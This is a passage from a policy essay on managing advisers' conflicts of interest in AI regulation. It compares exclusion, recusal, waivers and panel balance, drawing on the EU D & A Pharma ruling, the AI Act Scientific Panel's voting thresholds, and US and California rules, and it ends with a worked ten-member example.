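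Public positions on thresholds differ by more than the biases in the table. Some campaigners want 10^25 FLOP and others favour 10^26, a gap of 0.5 on the model's scale. That is twice the bias at which an adviser can no longer say anything credible, so if the gap came entirely from interests, a government could learn nothing from either side alone. Some of the gap surely comes from honest disagreement about how much danger a given amount of compute implies, but no study has measured how much.

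## Choosing between exclusion, recusal, waiver and balance

After an agency reads its advisers' declarations, it has to decide what to do about any conflicts. It can keep an adviser off the panel (exclusion), keep her on but out of certain matters (recusal), or let her take part despite the conflict (waiver). It can also appoint people with different ties and rely on the group to offset individual biases (balance). The research on drug panels and patent examiners gives reason to worry about a tie to a single company, but it doesn't show which remedy works best. The choice depends on each remedy's drawbacks and which ties it misses.

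### Exclusion

Exclusion is easy to administer because officials make one decision about each person before the work starts, and nobody has to check whether members with conflicts left the room. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) defended exclusion for the Scientific Panel in its 2024 letter by quoting David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

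The AI Act takes a different approach in Article 68, which tells the AI Office to "actively manage" potential conflicts. ICCL quoted that phrase to dispute it. ICCL's fallback of sending conflicted experts to the Advisory Forum works only if readers know that forum members may represent an interest. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) obscures this by promising "independent technical expertise" from a forum whose members come partly from industry.

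The main cost of exclusion is the knowledge that leaves with the expert.

An exclusion rule can also skew a panel's membership. In October 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. It imposed no equivalent ban on people who worked for the industries it regulates, although the ordinary conflict rules still applied to them, so the policy fell mostly on academics. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the agency had not properly explained why it abandoned its earlier practice. An AI agency that excluded people for ties to AI laboratories but not for foundation grants, or the reverse, would skew its panel in the same way.

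Exclusion also does not address an expert's hope of a future job or strong prior beliefs, and it does not cover the consultants and secretariat staff who prepare the panel's papers.

### Impartial as a group

Zenner (2025) gave the opposing view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, while the Commission was choosing the panel's members. He advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act negotiations, but was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that the best AI researchers often have links to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this need not be a problem if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel "is impartial as a group".

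Zenner was mainly worried about expertise. Hundreds of people had applied, but he feared the nationality rules would produce a panel of generalists who knew little about the most advanced models. Strict exclusion would have shrunk the pool of specialists further. He didn't say how many members without ties would be enough, and the group's impartiality depends heavily on that number.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers most committees of outsiders that advise the US executive branch, requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing official or any special interest.

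Courts have struggled to apply the balance requirement. In 1989 three appeal judges reached three different views on a food safety committee that critics said lacked consumer advocates. One thought that courts had no standard for judging balance. In 2020 a federal judge had an easier case and ruled against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. A committee on AI thresholds made up only of laboratory staff would be open to the same challenge, but one with nine laboratory employees and a single critic might survive it.

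Balance lets an agency keep people whom exclusion would remove, but someone has to decide which differences matter. Suppose a panel has five members from laboratories and five from institutes funded by safety foundations. It looks balanced on whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, yet it may include nobody who doubts that compute is the right measure. Members with opposing views can also reliably correct each other's errors only if both sides can see the relevant records.

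### The *D & A Pharma* judgment

Under EU law, a group cannot cure one member's conflict of interest, at least when the group advises on a single company's case. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024).

D & A Pharma, a French company, wanted to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee consulted a group of outside experts and gave a second unfavourable opinion, and the European Commission refused authorisation in July 2020.

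The company objected to two of those experts. Expert B was the principal investigator in a late-stage European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. Expert A consulted for two pharmaceutical companies on individual products.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the complaint. It reasoned that nobody had shown bias, that neither expert led the group and that the group gave its opinion collectively. It also found that the two drugs were not rivals, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop.

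The Court of Justice disagreed on every point. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially. Impartiality has a subjective side, which concerns actual prejudice, and an objective side, which requires the body to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. A complainant therefore need not prove that an expert said or did anything wrong, which would be nearly impossible because the experts deliberated in confidence.

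The Court also held that any member can influence a discussion, even without chairing it, so a collective opinion does not remove the defect. Two drugs may compete if a doctor could switch a patient from one to the other as symptoms change. The EMA has broad discretion to weigh impartiality against the need for expertise, but it may not loosen its restrictions too far "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available".

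D & A Pharma won. The Court annulled the refusal because the EMA had broken its own guidelines, not directly because of the conflict. Under these guidelines, the committee would consult its standing expert group in the relevant field if an applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. The company had asked for the psychiatry group, but the committee convened a temporary one instead. In its letter, ICCL slightly oversimplified the case by citing it as a successful challenge to a panel's impartiality.

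The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) also goes slightly further than the judgment by reporting that an expert had a conflict. In the judgment, the Court faulted the lower court for not properly examining whether the drugs were rivals. Still, the Court wrote that a conflicted member "substantially vitiates the procedure", so a clear conflict would very probably have been enough without the other error.

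Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reports that on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, the EMA annulled its neurology group's advice on an Alzheimer's drug, which delayed the drug's approval.

In an earlier case, decided in June 2023, the Court overturned a ruling that had treated experts from a university hospital as if they were employees of a drug company (IEU Monitoring, 2023). An AI laboratory would therefore probably have a weak case against a professor whose only tie to industry was through her university's dealings.

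### Could a laboratory use the judgment?

Suppose a laboratory wants to escape the EU's extra duties. If its own records show that its model used more than 10^25 FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk follows from the AI Act itself. No panel advised on it, so the laboratory could not challenge the presumption by pointing to an adviser's conflict of interest.

A could more easily challenge a Commission decision that rejected its argument that the model exceptionally posed no systemic risk, or one that designated a model below the threshold after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Each decision would concern one company, so A could ask the General Court to annul it, normally within about two months.

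A would have its best case if a panel member owned shares in its rival, laboratory B, and helped to draft the alert. Extra duties for A benefit B, much as the refusal of Hopveus benefited a competing drug. If the stake was worth more than EUR 10,000, A could find it in the member's published declaration.

The Commission could reply that it had reached its own view. As artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, an alert allows it to request documents from the developer and evaluate the model before deciding anything. This defence is reasonable, and stronger if the Commission's own tests would have been enough without the alert. But it could fail, because in the Hopveus case there were also two steps between the experts and the final decision, and the Court still thought their opinion could be decisive.

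Other ties would help A less:

- A member who left B three years ago and kept no shares has no current interest in B. The Court was dealing with experts who were working for companies at the time.
- A foundation that funds a member's employer makes no money when A has more duties. A could still argue that there was a legitimate doubt, particularly if the foundation had publicly demanded action against this model.
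- A member with shares in A itself is of little use to A, since any bias would probably run in its favour.

Even a win in court might do little for a developer. D & A Pharma obtained its annulment three years and eight months after the refusal. The Court declined to order the EMA to convene the psychiatry group, so the company won a fresh decision, not an authorisation. A case does not automatically suspend the decision, and a developer's model would probably be obsolete by the time it won. The AI Act offers a quicker route, since a developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The threat of litigation could still make officials reluctant to rely on a panel with obvious conflicts.

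The judgment gives weaker grounds for challenging a change to the 10^25 threshold itself. Article 41 protects people in the handling of their own affairs, whereas a delegated act that moves the threshold applies to every developer.

### Recusal and the missing votes

Recusal lets an agency keep an expert for everything except the matters where she has a conflict. The European Commission's guidance for panel members would let it exclude someone from only the vote. After *D & A Pharma*, that would be legally unsafe in a case about one company, because the Court also objected to a conflicted member taking part in the discussion.

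Somebody also has to notice when a recusal is due. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. That subject is general until a member mentions a particular laboratory's incident. A colleague with shares in that laboratory, or in a rival, may then need to leave.

Recusals also make it harder for the panel to reach its voting thresholds. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, an alert needs "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel", which means 31 of 60. A request for information from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, or 20. The regulation counts all members, not only those who may vote, so a recusal has the same effect as a vote against. If 20 members recuse themselves, an alert needs the support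 of 31 of the other 40.

| Members recused | Members left | Votes needed for an alert under the regulation | Votes needed if only those left counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 (52% of those left) | 31 |
| 8 | 52 | 31 (60%) | 27 |
| 20 | 40 | 31 (78%) | 21 |
| 29 | 31 | 31 (100%) | 16 |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 |

Suppose 70% of 60 members think a model is dangerous enough for an alert. If everyone votes, the alert passes with 42 votes. If 20 members are recused and 70% of the rest support the alert, it gets 28 votes and fails.

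A strict recusal rule could therefore protect the company it is supposed to guard against. If any grant from a laboratory required recusal, a laboratory that funded 30 members' research would block any alert about its own model. This could happen unintentionally, since laboratories fund many academics for ordinary reasons. Information requests are harder to block, because they remain possible until more than 40 members are recused. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, so it can still act if an alert is blocked.

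The regulation has no clause on abstentions or recused members. Article 8 leaves voting to the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel adopts in agreement with its secretariat, so the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre have to agree to any rule on how abstentions and recusals are counted. The rules of procedure must be public, but the Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention them, though it does mention the members' declarations of interest.

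Those rules can't do much about the 31 votes needed for an alert. Article 18 lets the panel add "more specific procedures" for alerts, but the minimum is still a majority of the members. A lawyer could argue that "members" means members entitled to vote, though this strains the text. It would be safer for the Commission to amend the regulation so that recused members aren't counted, and to require a minimum number of participants so that a handful of people can't issue an alert.

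The rules of procedure can also settle how recusal works in a silence procedure, where a proposal passes unless enough members object by a deadline. If the rules don't exclude recused members from the count, a member who stays silent because of a conflict could help pass the alert.

The choice of which members do the work probably matters more than the final vote. For each task, the Commission may appoint a lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. Only these three can see documents that a developer hands over at the panel's request. The AI Office can refuse them access if it foresees risks to data security or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list owning shares in a competitor as a ground for refusal. Checking these three for conflicts before they open another company's training records would prevent more harm than recusing 20 others from the vote.

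### Waivers

A waiver requires only a written justification and keeps the expert's knowledge available. But it does not reduce the conflict, and an expert who expects one has less reason to sell her shares. The person who signs the waiver is often the person who wants the advice, so waivers are refused less often than they should be.

The guidance for the Scientific Panel does not list waivers, but officials can reach much the same result by concluding that a declared interest is not a conflict. They don't have to publish that conclusion, whereas outsiders can request a copy of a waiver granted in the United States.

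The US rules for drug advisory committees are better still. When the Food and Drug Administration grants a waiver, it must post the type, nature and size of the financial interest and its reasons for the waiver on its website. It must normally do this at least 15 days before the meeting, so critics can object before the vote. An AI agency could copy this rule almost word for word.

Waivers also depend on what experts declare, so they cannot deal with a tie that the declaration form doesn't ask about, such as an agreement not to criticise a former employer.

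### What laws and bills require

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had an unusually strict conflict clause for the people who would decide on thresholds. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the state's yearly updates to the definition of a covered model. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, either at appointment or during their term. They also had to be free of outside influence and could not take a job incompatible with their duties.

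The same bill reserved a seat for someone from the AI industry. The two provisions were compatible because the bill covered few developers. The founder of a small AI company could have taken the seat, but a Google employee with Google shares could not. The bill had no look-back period, so an engineer could have resigned, sold her shares and joined the board the same week. A foundation grant would have mattered only if somebody considered it an outside influence.

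SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such board. It relies on outside input for the annual recommendation on its definitions but has no conflict-of-interest clause for the people who give that input. The state's general ethics law, the Political Reform Act, partly fills this gap by barring officials from decisions that would materially affect a company in which they have invested $2,000 or more. Members of purely advisory groups are usually exempt, but they can lose the exemption if officials regularly adopt their recommendations without significant changes. An informal group of compute experts whose figures the department always accepted might eventually come under the Act.

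New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act appears to have no conflict clause of its own for outside experts who might advise that office. New York's Public Officers Law covers the office's staff, and it is stricter on former employees than the federal section 207. For two years, a former employee may not appear before her old agency or accept pay for work on a matter before it. During that time, a former official could not be paid to draft a laboratory's submission to the office, though federal law would allow this.

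Other texts deal with the independence of auditors. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, with independence from the AI industry as one criterion. California's AB 1405, which provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state, and Illinois' SB 315 also address auditors' independence. In the EU, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who may evaluate models with systemic risk.

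Rules like these exist mainly to stop auditors from going easy on clients. An auditor can comply with them and still gain when a government lowers its threshold, so a government that consults audit firms on thresholds needs a separate rule for that conflict of interest.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, but their short framework did not specify those rules. Senator Warren's SEER Act, a 2025 bill, would bring the rules for special government employees closer to those for regular officials. Section 208 already applies in full to special government employees, so for threshold advisers the bill would mainly strengthen other rules, such as those on disclosure.

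### A procedure for a small agency

A small agency could use the remedies in this order:

1. Separate general questions from questions about one company. If a general question would in practice decide a single company's case, treat it as a question about that company.
2. Before looking for advisers, list the companies, audit firms and campaigning funders that would gain or lose from each answer.
3. Collect declarations that cover the EU form's questions and add the size of each holding, the share of the employer's budget that each funder provides, current job talks, and any agreement not to criticise a former employer.
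4. Exclude anyone who works for an affected company or who has a large stake in one and can't or won't sell it. Fill the gaps from a reserve list.
5. Recuse members from cases about companies to which they have a recent or continuing tie. Recusal covers the papers, the discussion and the vote. Count majorities among those who may vote, and set a minimum number of participants.
6. Look at who is left for each question, and invite evidence from any viewpoint or skill that is missing.
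7. Consider a waiver only if nobody else can supply a specific piece of knowledge. An official outside the unit that wants the advice should sign it, and the agency should publish it before the meeting.
8. Publish the declarations and record who sat out of what.

The order matters because each step changes the panel the next step applies to. Checking balance before recusals would give the wrong answer, and an agency that starts with waivers may never find out whether it needed them.

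The agency should publish only rules it intends to keep. In the EU, *D & A Pharma* shows that a court may annul a decision because officials ignored their own guidelines. A promise to always consult a particular expert group is risky if half the group might be recused.

Suppose a national agency has chosen ten advisers for two questions. The first is whether to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The second is whether laboratory A's newest model used more than 10^25 FLOP, though A reports that it used 9 × 10^24. The agency counts a stake of more than $10,000 in an affected company as large, and a former job as recent for one year.

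| Member | Tie | Raising the threshold | A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 of unlisted shares in A, which she can't sell | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | $8,000 of shares in a listed chip maker | Takes part | Takes part |
| 3 | On leave from laboratory B, with unvested shares | Excluded | Excluded |
| 4 | Left A five months ago, no shares | Takes part | Recused |
| 5 | Left B three years ago, no shares | Takes part | Takes part |
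| 6 | Works for a non-profit that tests A's models; a safety foundation provides 70% of its budget | Takes part | Recused |
| 7 | Works for a think tank; the same foundation provides 60% of its budget | Takes part | Takes part |
| 8 | Professor with a current research grant from A | Takes part | Recused |
| 9 | No financial ties, but has argued in print for 10^25 | Takes part | Takes part |
| 10 | None | Takes part | Takes part |

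Members 1 and 3 could stay if they gave up their shares and member 3 also resigned from B. Neither does, so the agency replaces them with two specialists from a public supercomputing centre who can measure compute but have never trained a frontier model.

All ten members can now work on the general question, and six votes make a majority. Members 4 and 8 have ties to A, and member 5 used to work for B. Members 6 and 7 depend on the same foundation, so the agency should be careful about treating their agreement as two independent opinions. If the foundation has campaigned against raising the threshold, neither of them should write the first draft. Member 8 should not write it either, because of her grant from A.

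The panel has nobody from the small companies that a higher threshold would exempt, so the agency asks several of them for written evidence and publishes it. It can also take evidence from members 1 and 3, as long as it labels them as having a stake in the outcome.

Seven members can work on A's model. At least five are required, and four votes make a majority. If the agency had counted majorities on the full panel, it would need six votes. Without the two replacements, only five members would be left, so a majority would be impossible whatever the evidence showed.

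A may object to Member 5 because she used to work for a rival. She left three years ago and has no shares, and the agency records those reasons for keeping her. She is also the only one of the seven who has trained a frontier model. Member 7 stays because the question is how much compute A used, and his think tank's funder gains no money from the answer. If the funder had asked the agency to investigate A, he should step aside.

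The seven may still find parts of A's training log hard to follow. Member 4 knows how A keeps its records, so the agency first sends him written questions about the log's format, files his answers and lets A comment on them. He does not see the panel's draft or join its discussion. If his answers are clear enough, he doesn't need a waiver. Otherwise, the agency can waive his recusal to let him go through the log with one of the seven, but he still wouldn't discuss the finding or vote on it.

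His recusal ends seven months later, a year after he left A. If the agency then has to examine A's next model, he can join the work as long as he has no new tie to declare.
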